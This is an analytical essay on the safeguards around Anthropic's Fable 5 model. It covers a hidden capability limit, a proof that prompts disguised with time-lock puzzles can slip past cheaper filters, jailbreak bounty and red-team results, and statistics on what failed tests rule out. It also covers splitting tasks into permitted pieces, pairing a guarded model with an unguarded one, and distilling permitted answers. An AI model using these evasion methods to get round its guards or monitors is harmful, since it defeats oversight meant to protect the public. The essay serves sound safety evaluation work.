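### Limits that users could not see

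Anthropic at first hid one of Fable's safeguards, which limited its help with frontier AI development. The original system card, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, said these limits "will not be visible to the user". Fable would give less effective help instead of refusing or switching to a weaker model. Anthropic wanted to avoid speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems without comparable safeguards.

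The company said it could do this by altering the user's prompt, using steering vectors (numbers added to the model's internal activity to shift its behaviour), or applying a light form of fine-tuning that changes or adds a small number of weights. Fable would therefore not have been exactly the same model as Mythos for requests affected by the fine-tuning. Anthropic expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations, according to robotwave in *AI Waves 13*.

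Hiding a safeguard makes it harder to attack. A user who gets a mediocre answer instead of a visible block may think the model is just not capable enough, and so not know to try different wording. Anthropic, quoted in Willison (2026), explained that a visible safeguard has to be robust because users can probe it, whereas an invisible one can be narrower.

But users flagged by mistake can't see the safeguard either, so a researcher might get worse results for weeks without knowing why. Users can't complain about a mistake they don't know about, so Anthropic would lose the early warning that Saltzer and Schroeder valued. Interconnects was particularly concerned about people outside the big companies who study AI and help others use it. They were a small share of Fable's users, but Interconnects believed their work helps keep the technology safe.

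Anthropic reversed the decision on 11 June, two days after the launch. It made the safeguard visible, and requests that trigger it now go to an Opus model. "We made the wrong tradeoff," the company told Fortune (2026), and it warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. Willison welcomed the change but thought Anthropic should drop the restriction on AI development.

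### Disguises that a cheaper filter cannot detect

The proof by Ball and Gluch and their four co-authors about filters outside a model shows how an attacker could exploit a guard's smaller computing power. It rests on these assumptions:

- Some prompts make the model give harmful answers.
- The filter's designers can test the model in advance, but in use the filter can't see inside the model and runs much faster than it.
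- The filter has to accept nearly all prompts from some large and varied supply of innocent ones. Without this condition, it could simply block everything.
- Time-lock puzzles exist. These are problems that someone can set quickly but that nobody else can solve without a certain amount of computing time.

In a small example of such a puzzle, the solver starts with 2 and squares it ten times, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by 77. The results are 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and finally 16. Someone who knows that 77 = 7 × 11 can take a shortcut. They multiply 7 − 1 by 11 − 1 to get 60, divide $2^{10}$ = 1,024 by 60 to get a remainder of 4, and calculate $2^4$ = 16. In a real puzzle, the number in place of 77 is so large that nobody else can find its factors, and there are so many squarings that the filter doesn't have time to do them. As far as anyone knows, using more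 computers at once doesn't help, because each squaring needs the result of the one before.

The attacker encrypts a harmful request, using the puzzle's answer as the key, and then hides the encrypted request and the puzzle in ordinary text. To do this, the attacker has a language model write an innocent prompt, perhaps about gardening. A language model normally uses random numbers to help choose each word, but the attacker replaces them with the encrypted material, which looks just as random. The resulting prompt reads like any other the model might have written.

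The protected model in the proof works backwards from the words to the random numbers. It solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out. A filter without time to solve the puzzle can't tell this prompt from a harmless one about gardening. Neither a wide safety margin around biology nor a more powerful second stage would help, because nothing about the prompt would make the first stage escalate it.

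The weak point in applying this argument to Fable is that the protected model has to search ordinary prompts for hidden puzzles without being told to. The authors acknowledge that such behaviour may be contrived, and nobody has shown that Fable does it. An attacker could try telling Fable how to decode the message, but the guard could read those instructions too. Sharma and colleagues specifically trained their first classifier to block attempts to set up a code.

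The proof also doesn't cover Fable's probe. Once the model had decrypted a harmful request, its activations would probably contain signs of it, and the proof leaves open whether a probe would detect them. If the model then answered in plain words, the classifier could still detect the harmful content in the answer.

The authors separately prove that harm can be hidden in a model's answer so that no practical filter can find it, even one with more computing power than the model. Their example is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly steering a company away from certain kinds of customer. This matters mainly for models that mislead their users. It applies less when a user wants a working exploit, which a guard has a better chance of recognising.

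Another version of the proof assumes that the attacker and the model share a secret, and shows that no efficient filter can then detect the hidden requests, even one with more computing power than the model. Ordinary users of Fable have no such secret, but a customer who could fine-tune the model might be able to teach it one. Halawi and colleagues did a crude version of this when they taught a model to use coded messages, but the messages in the proof look completely ordinary.

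Ball, Gluch and their co-authors argue that people should take even contrived weaknesses seriously. They cite a flaw in programs that run on the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, which seemed like a theoretical curiosity until thieves used it to steal over $60 million in 2016. Attackers have already used a simpler version of the same idea against Claude. They scattered a request through harmless text, and the model could put the pieces together but the first classifier could not. Those disguises made Claude much worse at science questions, whereas the model in the proof loses none of its ability. Fable's safeguards are therefore safer if disguises keep making the model less useful, but a more capable model may be better at seeing through a disguise without losing much of its ability.

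## What jailbreak tests have found and how much they prove

The third premise of Anthropic's argument is that the guards detect dangerous requests even when determined people disguise them. Inspecting a classifier can't settle whether this is true, so developers ask people to attack it. The tests so far suggest that skilled attackers need days rather than minutes to make much progress against Fable's cybersecurity guard, but this is much weaker evidence about what attackers could do with months.

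### The first bounties

Anthropic first tested this kind of guard on a large scale with the prototype that Sharma and colleagues described in January 2025. The company offered outside testers up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that would get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. The 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours on it over two months, and none succeeded. But the prototype refused far too many ordinary requests for everyday use.

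In February Anthropic put a later version online for a week and invited anyone to try to get past it in eight stages. Participants spent roughly 3,700 hours trying, and four got through all eight stages, one with a universal jailbreak. The systems and testers were different, so we can't compare the two results directly, but the first result didn't mean that nobody could break a guard of this kind.

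The UK's AISI reported in December 2025 that it had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested, but that jailbreaking was getting harder. Its experts needed about ten minutes to get past one model's biology safeguards, and over seven hours for a model released six months later. Fable probably has universal jailbreaks too, so it makes sense to ask how much work it takes to find one.

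### The tests of Fable 5

For most of its tests, Anthropic wrote a series of attack tasks, such as exploiting a flaw, building ransomware or taking over a target machine. It chose tasks that weaker Claude models could usually complete, so that a failure would suggest the safeguards had worked, not that the model lacked the skill. It gave some of the tasks to bounty hunters and to companies that specialise in attacking AI systems, including Trajectory Labs and 10a Labs. AISI also tested the safeguards, using methods it chose itself.

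| Tester | System attacked | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | about 100,000 attempts, roughly 1,000 hours | two narrow jailbreaks, no universal one |
| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | no jailbreak |
| AISI | Fable 5's final safeguards | a few hours, then about two more days | answers to single questions, then several steps of some longer attacks |
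| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | five days adapting one method, about five more on another | a Firefox exploit and some simpler tasks, no universal jailbreak |
| 10a Labs | mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | about 20 hours | no working ransomware |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | up to 400 turns per run | about 5% of short tasks |

The best-known result comes from a bounty in which participants spent over 1,000 hours attacking Opus 4.8 without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic cited this result in its launch announcement to support its case for Fable 5, a different model. The classifier was the same, but Anthropic had to train a separate probe for Opus 4.8. Only the much smaller private competition used Fable 5 itself.

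The 1,000 hours are also an estimate, which Anthropic calculated from the number of attempts. That averages 36 seconds per attempt, so many were probably quick variations on earlier ones.

Participants in both competitions could write the model's standing instructions, give it extra tools and consult other models, as long as the model under attack did the important thinking. They couldn't connect their own software directly to the model, which ruled out heavy automation, or return to an earlier point in the conversation after a block. Anthropic mentions both limits and adds that screening participants for the private competition reduced the number of attempts.

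The two successful jailbreaks in the public competition worked only on simpler tasks with more legitimate uses. Each needed wording or software made specifically for its task.

AISI got further in less time. Within a few hours, its testers had a jailbreak that produced answers to single questions about finding and exploiting flaws. After about two more days, they had extended it to longer tasks in which the model uses tools, and could sometimes get the model through several steps of an attack. They could not yet reliably get it to complete a whole attack, and were still working on this when Anthropic released Fable. AISI warned against using these times to compare Fable with other models, because it had little time to test and had to adapt its methods to a new kind of task.

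Another outside partner, which Anthropic doesn't name, asked Fable 5 single harmful questions with and without 30 publicly known jailbreaks. Fable complied with none of these requests. AISI's testers got answers to much the same kind of question, so the results probably differ because the test methods did. Anthropic can train its classifier on publicly known jailbreaks. A new jailbreak that experts design for that classifier is a harder test and closer to what a serious attacker would do.

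Trajectory Labs used one strategy to make Opus 4.8 exploit a flaw in Firefox despite the added safeguards. It had developed the strategy against an earlier version of the safeguards, then took five days to adapt it to the version Anthropic launched. The success is notable because Opus 4.8 rarely completes Firefox exploits even without these safeguards. We don't know whether the strategy would have worked on Fable 5, which has a different probe. The Opus 4.8 result explains why Anthropic specified "on our production system" when it wrote in the launch announcement that it had seen no successful jailbreaks on complex, realistic tasks.

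The least successful testers also had less time. 10a Labs spent about 20 hours trying various established techniques on a single ransomware task. It observed that the classifiers reacted to the overall pattern of an attack once enough pieces had appeared together, not just to suspicious words. A third company, ALICE, found the guard inconsistent on borderline requests but couldn't get Opus 4.8 to complete any of the tasks.

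Anthropic also built an automated attacker from a version of Opus 4.7 without trained refusals. The attacker has up to 400 turns to get the target model to complete a short task, and unlike the bounty hunters, it can go back and try another approach after being blocked. It completed 5.4% of the tasks with Fable 5 and 56.6% with Opus 4.8 under that model's usual safeguards, according to SC Media, a cybersecurity news site. The tasks were mostly simple, and some involved only encrypting files on a remote server, so Anthropic doesn't regard the 5.4% success rate as a significant weakness.

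Anthropic expected the classifiers to hold up for "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts". The results fit that expectation fairly well, if holding up means preventing complete attacks rather than single answers. But several days is a short time for a criminal group, let alone a government. The third premise therefore holds only in a limited form, in which the guard delays an attack and someone has to notice it before it succeeds.

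### What counts as universal

Shortly after the launch, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 with prompts alone. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* (2026) reports Anthropic's reply that it wasn't a real jailbreak. Such disputes are hard to avoid when the guard is meant to allow some security work. Anthropic may permit an impressive answer, or the fallback model may have written it.

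Anthropic's claims about universal jailbreaks also depend on how the term is defined. According to the security firm Penligent, Anthropic said on 12 June that the US government, AISI, private testers and its own staff had attacked Fable for thousands of hours before the launch without finding a jailbreak that broadly bypassed the safeguards across a wide range of cyber capabilities. AISI's first jailbreak worked in more than one field, but only for single questions. Calling that a narrow jailbreak or an unfinished universal one is partly a matter of judgement. At the launch, Anthropic claimed only that outside companies had found no universal jailbreak for long tasks, and it acknowledged that AISI had made progress towards one.

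For version 5.1, Anthropic used a different standard, reporting no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5 or Fable 5.1. Such a jailbreak is easy to find and turn into an attack, works on many tasks, and lets attackers do far more than they already could. A universal jailbreak that took an expert team a month to find might not count, so the claim is weaker than saying that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, but it is more relevant to public safety.

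Someone may have a universal jailbreak even though nobody has publicly announced one. A researcher who finds one may want credit for it, but a criminal has good reason to keep it secret, because Anthropic would fix it if it found out.

### Versions 5.1 and 5.2

Anthropic improved its automated attacker before testing Fable 5.1. Each task now runs in a sealed environment and has a goal that software can check, such as making the victim's files unreadable. Other tasks include stealing data, exploiting known flaws in widely used software and making a program copy itself to other machines. The attacker still has 400 calls to the target model and learns when the guard has blocked it.

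Anthropic also removed two tasks, added seven and ran the test eight times for each model, so the new scores aren't comparable with the earlier 5.4%. It repeated the test on Fable 5 under the new conditions and found the two versions about equally robust. That is a good result for 5.1, since its weights are better at writing exploits and its guard blocks defensive work less often.

The companies that tested Fable 5.1 attacked that model itself and not a stand-in:

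- **Trajectory Labs** spent about 74 hours and sent over 6,500 requests. It found no universal jailbreak and got no complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, although it sometimes got one by splitting the work into permitted pieces and using a second model.
- **10a Labs** sent over 6,700 prompts, some written by people and some by software, and got nothing it could use as a weapon.
- **Gray Swan**, which also runs the bounty, used an automated attacker that it had trained on many jailbreaking strategies, including ones that people had used in its competitions.

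Gray Swan's attacker tried 100 harmful questions and 100 dual-use ones, and got useful answers to two of the dual-use questions and none of the harmful ones. In a separate test on 24 pieces of code with known flaws, the attacker could get Fable 5.1 to find the flaws and sometimes to write an input that demonstrated one. Anthropic permits both of these, and the attacker never got a working exploit.

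These results include no tests by AISI. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reported that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first submitting it to AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute before a release. Only US organisations had access to the restricted version at first. AISI had made more progress against Fable 5's safeguards than almost any other tester, so its absence makes the results for 5.1 harder to interpret. Fewer successful jailbreaks may mean that the safeguards had improved, or that Anthropic hadn't asked the testers most likely to break them.

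AISI took part in testing version 5.2, but Mowshowitz lists its work under alignment tests, which examine how the model itself behaves, rather than under cybersecurity. Anthropic claims that the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones, but Pogorelec gives no jailbreak figures to support this. The new safeguards block far fewer cybersecurity requests, which is a large enough change that the earlier results are only indirect evidence about them.

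### What a test with no successes can rule out

We can work out how much a run of failures proves. Suppose that testers find universal jailbreaks at an average rate of $\lambda$ per hour, and that every hour offers the same chance. The probability that they find none in $T$ hours is

$$P(\text{none}) = e^{-\lambda T}$$

If $\lambda$ is very small, finding none is what we should expect. As $\lambda$ grows, finding none becomes a stranger piece of luck. Statisticians usually stop believing in such luck when its probability falls below 5%, which happens when

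$$e^{-\lambda T} = 0.05, \qquad \lambda T = \ln 20 \approx 3, \qquad \lambda \approx \frac{3}{T}$$

If testers attack a system for 1,000 hours without success, the highest success rate we can't rule out at 95% confidence is about 3 per 1,000 hours, a result known as the rule of three. If attackers then spent 100,000 hours on the same system, about 50 people working full time for a year, they might succeed up to about 300 times.

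That figure isn't a forecast, because the true rate may be far lower, many of the 300 jailbreaks would be repeats, and Anthropic would fix the ones it noticed. But it shows how little the bounty rules out. At the highest rate consistent with the bounty's results, an attacker would need an average of 333 hours, or about eight working weeks, to find a first universal jailbreak.

| Hours without a universal jailbreak | Shortest average time to find one that the result can't rule out |
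|---|---|
| 74 (Trajectory Labs on Fable 5.1) | 25 hours |
| 1,000 (public bounty on Opus 4.8) | 333 hours |
| 3,000 (the first bounty, reported in January 2025) | 1,000 hours |
| 300,000 (an imaginary test) | 100,000 hours |

The last row shows why testing alone can't provide strong assurance. To show that a universal jailbreak takes at least 100,000 hours to find, Anthropic would need about 150 people to attack the same system full time for a year without finding one.

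The same rule applies to Gray Swan's questions. Its attacker failed on all 100 harmful questions, but the success rate on similar questions could still be as high as 3%. The attacker succeeded on 2 of the 100 dual-use questions, which puts the upper limit for that type at about 6%. These limits are less informative because we don't know whether the 200 questions were typical of what attackers want.

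The chance that the rate is below the 95% confidence limit also depends on what we had reason to believe before the test, so it isn't necessarily 95%. Someone who knows that AISI has broken every earlier system should be less reassured by 1,000 hours of testing without a jailbreak than someone who doesn't know this.

### Why attackers may do better than the limit

The rule treats an hour of testing as equal to an hour of attack, which is right only if testers and attackers are equally skilled. The Fable 5 results show how much skill varies. Public bounty hunters found two narrow jailbreaks in roughly 1,000 hours, while AISI's experts needed a few hours to get answers to single questions and about two days to get through parts of longer attacks. The tasks and systems differed, but if attackers are as skilled as AISI's team, the bounty hunters' average results per hour are a poor guide to what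 those attackers can do.

The rule also assumes that each hour of searching is equally likely to produce a jailbreak, but people learn from what they have tried. If a jailbreak always takes one person 50 hours of continuous work to find, 500 people who each spend two hours on it will put in 1,000 hours and never find it. The total number of hours in a bounty therefore matters less than how long the best participants kept going, which Anthropic did not report.

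Finally, the rule applies only if the system stays the same. A result for Opus 4.8 with one probe doesn't automatically apply to Fable 5 with another, nor does a result for Fable 5 automatically apply to Fable 5.2 after Anthropic has retrained the classifiers. Updates can help the defender. Trajectory Labs had to spend five days repairing its method after an update, and an attacker who faced frequent updates would have to keep repeating that work. But an update meant to reduce false positives can also create a weakness that nobody has tested for.

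The limit may also overstate the danger. Testers can usually keep trying after repeated blocks, while Anthropic might close an ordinary user's account for triggering them. Attackers may be less skilled than the testers or give up sooner. The calculation is most useful for guarding against overconfidence.

### Why a rate per attempt is not a rate per attacker

A high block rate can be just as misleading. The classifier that Anthropic added after the June suspension blocks the technique behind the suspension "in over 99% of cases", according to Poireault. If a guard blocks each attempt with probability $b$ and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts gets through is

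$$1 - b^{\,n}$$

If a safeguard blocks 99% of attempts, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a $1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$ chance of succeeding at least once. "Over 99%" could mean 99.9%, which would lower that chance to about 10%.

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of getting past the guard, about 63% of attackers who try 100 times will succeed at least once. If instead 1% of attackers have found a wording that always works and the rest have wordings that never do, only 1% will ever succeed, however often they try. The guard blocks 99% of attempts in both cases, so the published block rate can't distinguish them. To tell them apart, Anthropic would have to report what happens when the same person keeps trying.

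Closing accounts can also change the result. If Anthropic closed every account after ten blocked attempts, the attacker with a 1% chance each time would have about a 10% chance of success per account. With ten accounts, their overall chance would be back to 63%. The protection then depends on how hard it is to get another account, and resellers already open thousands of them.

The automated test of Fable 5 comes closer to measuring a whole attack, because it counts success after as many as 400 turns. Its weakness is that Anthropic chose that limit. If every run on every task had the same independent 5.4% chance of success, at least one of ten runs would succeed about 43% of the time. Anthropic says the successes were concentrated in simple, dual-use tasks, in which case more attempts would help much less with the dangerous ones. We could check this if Anthropic published the success rate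 for each task at several turn limits, such as 400, 4,000 and 40,000.

Repetition can also help the defender when an attack takes many steps. If a jailbreak gets each step past the guard nine times out of ten, an attack that needs 50 steps in a row will succeed only about 0.5% of the time, since $0.9^{50} \approx 0.005$. This may partly explain why AISI got single answers quickly but couldn't reliably complete long attacks.

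The advantage disappears if the attacker can repeat a blocked step without starting over. Fifty steps would then take only about 56 tries in total. Anthropic gave its automated attacker this ability, which the bounty hunters lacked, because real attackers could have it. A bounty that leaves it out may make long attacks look much harder than they are.

### Who chose the tests, and what outsiders could check

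Anthropic organised most of this testing. It wrote most of the tasks, hired the companies, decided how much access they had and summarised the results. It also reviewed Trajectory Labs' reports of possible breaks in Fable 5.1 and decided which ones fell within its rules. A company that wants more work from Anthropic may hesitate to report results that embarrass it, and Anthropic needed good results to justify the release.

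The payment rules partly offset these conflicts of interest. Bounty hunters earned money by breaking the guard, so anyone who found a jailbreak had a good reason to report it. The private competition later switched to hourly pay because it was so hard that Anthropic worried participants would leave. That change made their pay depend less on success.

Anthropic also published several results unfavorable to its own product, including AISI's progress and the Firefox exploit. Its system card listed the bounty's main weaknesses, but the launch announcement did not mention that the 1,000 hours were spent on another model.

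AISI was the most independent of the named testers because it is a government body, chose its own methods and supplied its own account of the results. However, it depended on Anthropic for early access and had little time to test before the release. In *Redeploying Fable 5*, Anthropic has promised to work more closely with the US government on pre-release tests, but the external jailbreak results it published for version 5.1 all came from companies. Government tests do little for public confidence if nobody publishes the results.

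People outside these arrangements can check some things. Fable is open to the public, so anyone can test whether it blocks a particular request, and Anthropic accepts reports of cybersecurity jailbreaks through HackerOne, a service that connects companies with independent security researchers. Anthropic also publishes a list of what the classifiers should block, which makes it easier to tell a jailbreak from a permitted answer.

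Reviewers without special access can't rerun the main tests, because they would need the same tasks, the transcripts and the exact version of the safeguards. They have to work largely from Anthropic's own documents. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Simula, 2026), by a Norwegian research centre, compares the system card with earlier ones from Anthropic and with those of OpenAI and Google to assess how transparent and verifiable the reporting is. It did not set out to test the models.

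A more convincing test would give several expert teams the final public version for weeks and let them use automation and retry blocked steps. The teams would publish how long each took to find its first universal jailbreak, and which teams never found one. Anthropic could leave its normal monitoring on and record how soon it noticed each team. Anthropic's case for wider release depends on how long the guard holds against skilled people and whether Anthropic detects them in that time. The test would provide evidence on both, though it couldn't show that the guard is unbreakable.

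## Harmful results assembled from permitted answers

A jailbreak test checks for answers that the guard should have blocked. The fourth premise of Anthropic's argument concerns a different failure, in which the guard handles every request correctly but the attacker combines individually harmless answers into a harmful result.

People who publish private data have long had this problem. Suppose a hospital puts its patient records online with the names removed. No single entry in a record identifies anyone, but a postcode, date of birth and sex together may fit only one person in town, and a neighbour can then look up the diagnosis. The same problem arises with software because programmers build it from parts. Ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment for the key, shares many functions with an ordinary backup program.

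### Why filtering by meaning has limits

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, describe a filter as a rule that lets a text through if it belongs to a permitted set and otherwise replaces it, for example with a refusal. Deciding whether a text belongs in the set is hard when the decision depends on the text's meaning. If the text is a computer program, its meaning is what the program does when it runs. Rice's theorem (1953) shows that no procedure can correctly decide for every possible program whether its behaviour is of a permitted kind. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem assumes unlimited memory and so doesn't strictly apply to real computers, but they point to virus detection as evidence that the problem is also hard in practice.

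Glukhov and colleagues also show that if a model can write its answers in any code the user describes, every harmless-looking answer could stand for a forbidden one. A filter that reads only the answers must then allow every answer or block every answer. This is less of a threat to Fable, because its classifier reads the request alongside the answer and its probe reads the model's internal activity. Glukhov and colleagues say their proof covers neither kind of guard.

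Splitting a task is harder to prevent. The user asks for the pieces in separate conversations and puts them together afterwards. If $e_1, \dots, e_n$ are the pieces and $S$ is the way they fit together, the forbidden result is

$$w = S(e_1, \dots, e_n)$$

The filter checks each piece but never receives $S$, so it has nothing to object to.

But the attacker needs to know $S$. Any model that can write the letters of the alphabet can supply all the pieces of every forbidden text, but only someone who already has the text knows what order to put them in. Splitting therefore helps an attacker most when the pieces take expertise to produce but are easy to combine.

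### Measuring what a safe answer gives away

If harmless-looking answers can help an attacker, we can measure the help by how much better the attacker does after reading them. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, start with a question whose answer the attacker should not learn. If the attacker gives the right answer a probability of $p$ before consulting the model and $p'$ afterwards, the leakage is

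$$p' \log \frac{p'}{p}$$

The logarithm measures how many times more likely the right answer now seems to the attacker. Multiplying by $p'$ lowers the score when the attacker is still almost sure to be wrong. A rise from 0.1 to 0.9 and a rise from 0.001 to 0.009 are both ninefold, but with natural logarithms the leakage is 1.98 for the first and 0.02 for the second.

The researchers used a small model to attack a larger model protected by a filter. The small model asked the larger one innocent-looking questions, then used the answers to attempt a multiple-choice question that the filter would have flagged. For comparison, they also used an automated jailbreak that tried to get the larger model to answer the flagged question directly. In biology, splitting the question leaked about twice as much as the jailbreak (0.95 against 0.43 with one attacking model, and 0.59 against 0.28 with another).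 It also triggered the filter less often. In chemistry, the advantage was statistically clear for only one of the two attacking models. Splitting probably looks more effective on multiple-choice questions than it would be on a long task, since a hint may be enough to choose between the options.

A developer could try to put a limit on leakage. The simplest method that Glukhov and colleagues study returns the model's real answer with probability $t$ and a blank otherwise:

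$$t = \frac{\text{permitted leakage}}{\text{leakage of the most revealing answer}}$$

If the most revealing answer would leak 2 units and the limit is 0.1, the model can answer only 5% of the time. The limit is much stricter when it covers many questions, because small leaks add up. If a total of 0.1 is split evenly over 100 independent answers, each can leak only 0.001, and the model could answer only one question in 2,000.

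No company would sell such a model, and a better method could leave most unrelated questions alone. But Glukhov and colleagues also prove a more general limit. An honest user with nearly the same question as the attacker can't learn much more than the attacker is allowed to. A vaccine researcher might therefore lose a lot of useful information, though someone asking about tax law need not lose any. Any such guarantee also requires the developer to specify which questions are dangerous and make assumptions about what attackers already know.

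### Combining a guarded model with an unguarded one

An attacker who can't assemble the pieces may use another model to do it. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, combined Anthropic's Claude 3 models, which refused harmful requests, with weaker open models that usually complied. In one test, the goal was working code with a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's strongest model, never produced such code on its own.

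| Weaker model | Success on its own | Success with Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 0% | 4.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.3% | 42.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3% | 49.7% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3% | 31.3% |

The middle column gives each weaker model's better result from working alone, either by answering a single request or by splitting the task and doing both parts itself. This separates the benefit of splitting from the benefit of Claude's help.

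Claude's help greatly improved Llama 2 70B's results. It added little to Llama 2 13B, which still almost always failed, and Mixtral's gain was small enough to be due to chance. Without the middle column, we might have credited Claude with all of Mixtral's 31.3%, although Mixtral could do most of that alone. We can learn little about Fable from these percentages, because another AI model judged whether the code worked and all of these models are now obsolete, but tests like this still need the middle column.

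### The Trajectory Labs test of Fable 5.1

Trajectory Labs found the same kind of weakness in Fable 5.1. In roughly 74 hours and over 6,500 requests, its testers got no complete exploit from Fable alone. But Anthropic reported in September 2026 that they had submitted 11 possible breaks of the safeguards across four tasks that each involved a publicly documented flaw.

Anthropic reviewed the transcripts. In one case, Fable had found and repaired a flaw, which the rules allow. In the other ten, the testers had split the task into requests that were defensive or educational on their own, such as explaining a type of flaw or writing a fix, which the rules also allow. In these sessions, the testers never told Fable their target or goal. When they did state the goal in a request, the safeguards blocked it.

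Four of the ten sessions led to a working exploit, each with the help of a less capable model. In three of them, the weaker model built the exploit from general material that Fable had supplied. The fourth involved Log4Shell, a notorious flaw from 2021 in widely used software. Fable wrote some of the components in fresh conversations, as if they were separate harmless jobs, and later ran the script that combined them. The weaker model wrote the part that aimed the attack at the target.

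By Anthropic's rules, the guard made no mistakes in any of the ten sessions, but the testers still got four exploits. Anthropic points out that each successful approach worked only for its own task, took a lot of manual work and depended on the second model for the critical steps. It also expects "less capable models to produce comparable results when unaided", which, if right, means that Fable contributed nothing important.

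The expectation is plausible. These flaws were already public, and people have written so much about Log4Shell that a weaker model could have learned in training how to exploit it. The weaker model also supplied the critical steps. But the system card reports no test of that model alone on the same tasks, so it has no equivalent of Jones and colleagues' middle column. It also doesn't name the model, which makes it hard for anyone else to run that test.

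An experiment could settle this by giving different groups of testers the same tasks and the same number of hours:

- One group uses only the weaker model.
- Another uses the weaker model together with Opus 4.8, which the public can use anyway.
- A third uses the weaker model together with Fable 5.1.

Each group needs its own testers, because someone who has solved a task with Fable's help already knows how to do it. At least some of the flaws should be too recent for any of the models to have learned about them in training. If the first group does as well as the third, Anthropic is right about these tasks. If only the third group does well, Fable's permitted answers give attackers help they couldn't get elsewhere.

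The experiment would have to be much larger than the original test. Suppose testers succeed in 40% of sessions with Fable's help and 10% with the weaker model alone. Each group would need about 32 sessions to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the success rate with the weaker model alone were 30%, each group would need about 360. An automated attacker could run that many sessions, though it might be worse than people at finding good ways to split a task. The four successes in ten sessions can't be used to estimate the success rate, because the ten are only the sessions that the testers thought worth reporting.

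The fourth premise is false if it means that permitted answers can never contribute to a forbidden result. It could still be true if it means only that they add nothing important to what attackers already have. Whether they do depends partly on which unguarded models are available. Anyone can now download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which performed about as well as Mythos 5 in AISI's simulated attacks. An attacker with such a model needs less help from Fable, but can also make better use of any help it gives.

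### Training another model on permitted answers

An attacker can use distillation, which means training a second model on the guarded model's permitted answers. The attacker doesn't need to know how to combine those answers, because the second model may learn a general skill from them and apply it to a forbidden task. After training, the attacker no longer needs the guarded model. Refusing to fine-tune Fable for customers doesn't prevent this, because the attacker is training a different model.

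Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, tested whether harmless answers could teach a harmful skill. They collected Claude's answers to harmless chemistry questions and used them to fine-tune open models that others had already modified never to refuse. They then gave the open models eight tasks about chemical weapons. Their measure was the share of the gap between the weak and strong models that the training closed:

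$$\frac{\text{score after training} - \text{score before training}}{\text{strong model's score} - \text{score before training}}$$

For example, if training raised the open model's score from 2 to 3 and the strong model scored 4.5, the training would have closed 40% of the gap. Training Llama 3.3 70B on answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet closed 38.8% of the gap. Training on chemistry textbooks or on the open model's own answers helped little or made the results worse, so the improvement seems to have come from the quality of Claude's answers.

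The researchers also tried the classifier-guarded version of Claude that Sharma and colleagues had used for their public challenge. The guard blocked 99.92% of the researchers' questions about making harmless compounds, so they asked about everyday subjects that involve some chemistry, and enough of those answers got through. Training on them closed 49.0% of the gap, compared with 47.2% for harmless chemistry answers from an unguarded Claude. The guard therefore provided essentially no protection against this method, even though it blocked nearly all of a neighbouring field.

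The classifiers still helped, because they kept attackers from collecting openly harmful answers. In a separate comparison, training on harmful answers closed 50.9% of the gap, while training on the most closely related harmless ones closed 33.7%. Using a stronger model made a bigger difference. Harmless answers from Claude 4 Opus closed 71.1% of the gap, measured against the same older Claude. Fable's fallback sends blocked requests to newer Opus models, so the answers a blocked user gets may be better training material than any in the experiment.

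The "40% of the gap" result doesn't show that the trained models pose 40% of the danger. All eight tasks came from one field, and an AI judge scored the written instructions without anyone carrying them out. The judge agreed with human experts in 88% of comparisons but lowered the score for only about half of the mistakes the researchers had planted, and one mistake can ruin a chemical procedure. The trained models also remained worse than the strong model on average.

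Training on answers about inorganic chemistry closed only 11.2% of the gap, because the test tasks were in organic chemistry. This limit is more useful to defenders, since a developer may need to restrict only the subjects closest to the danger. Anthropic took roughly this approach in August, when it loosened Fable's biology safeguards but kept the restrictions on virology and toxicology (Constantin, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). We don't know whether skills carry over between fields of biology as they do in chemistry. The result with everyday subjects also shows that closely related material can appear under unrelated headings.

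### Looking beyond a single conversation

A guard that keeps track of earlier events could detect some combinations, such as sending a message after reading a file, which Schneider's rule forbids. Anthropic could similarly run a monitor over all of an account's recent requests. In the Log4Shell session, such a monitor might have detected that components from separate conversations later appeared in one script.

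The monitor could not check every combination of requests separately, because an account with 1,000 requests has about 41 billion possible sets of four. It would have to assess the history as a whole, and many honest programmers also ask for one component at a time. It also never receives what the other model wrote. In the three sessions where the weaker model built the exploit, Fable contributed only generic, defensive or educational material, which might look much like the history of someone repairing a flaw. An attacker can also divide the requests among several accounts or go through a reseller.

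Anthropic has to store conversations to do any monitoring of this kind. When it launched Fable 5, it gave "attacks that operate across many requests" as one reason for its 30-day storage rule. *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* explains that the change affected only organisations with zero-data-retention agreements, since Anthropic already kept consumers' conversations. Thirty days is long enough to cover a burst of work like Trajectory Labs' 74 hours, but it wouldn't be enough against someone who collected the pieces over several months, unless Anthropic had noticed something suspicious early and kept the records.

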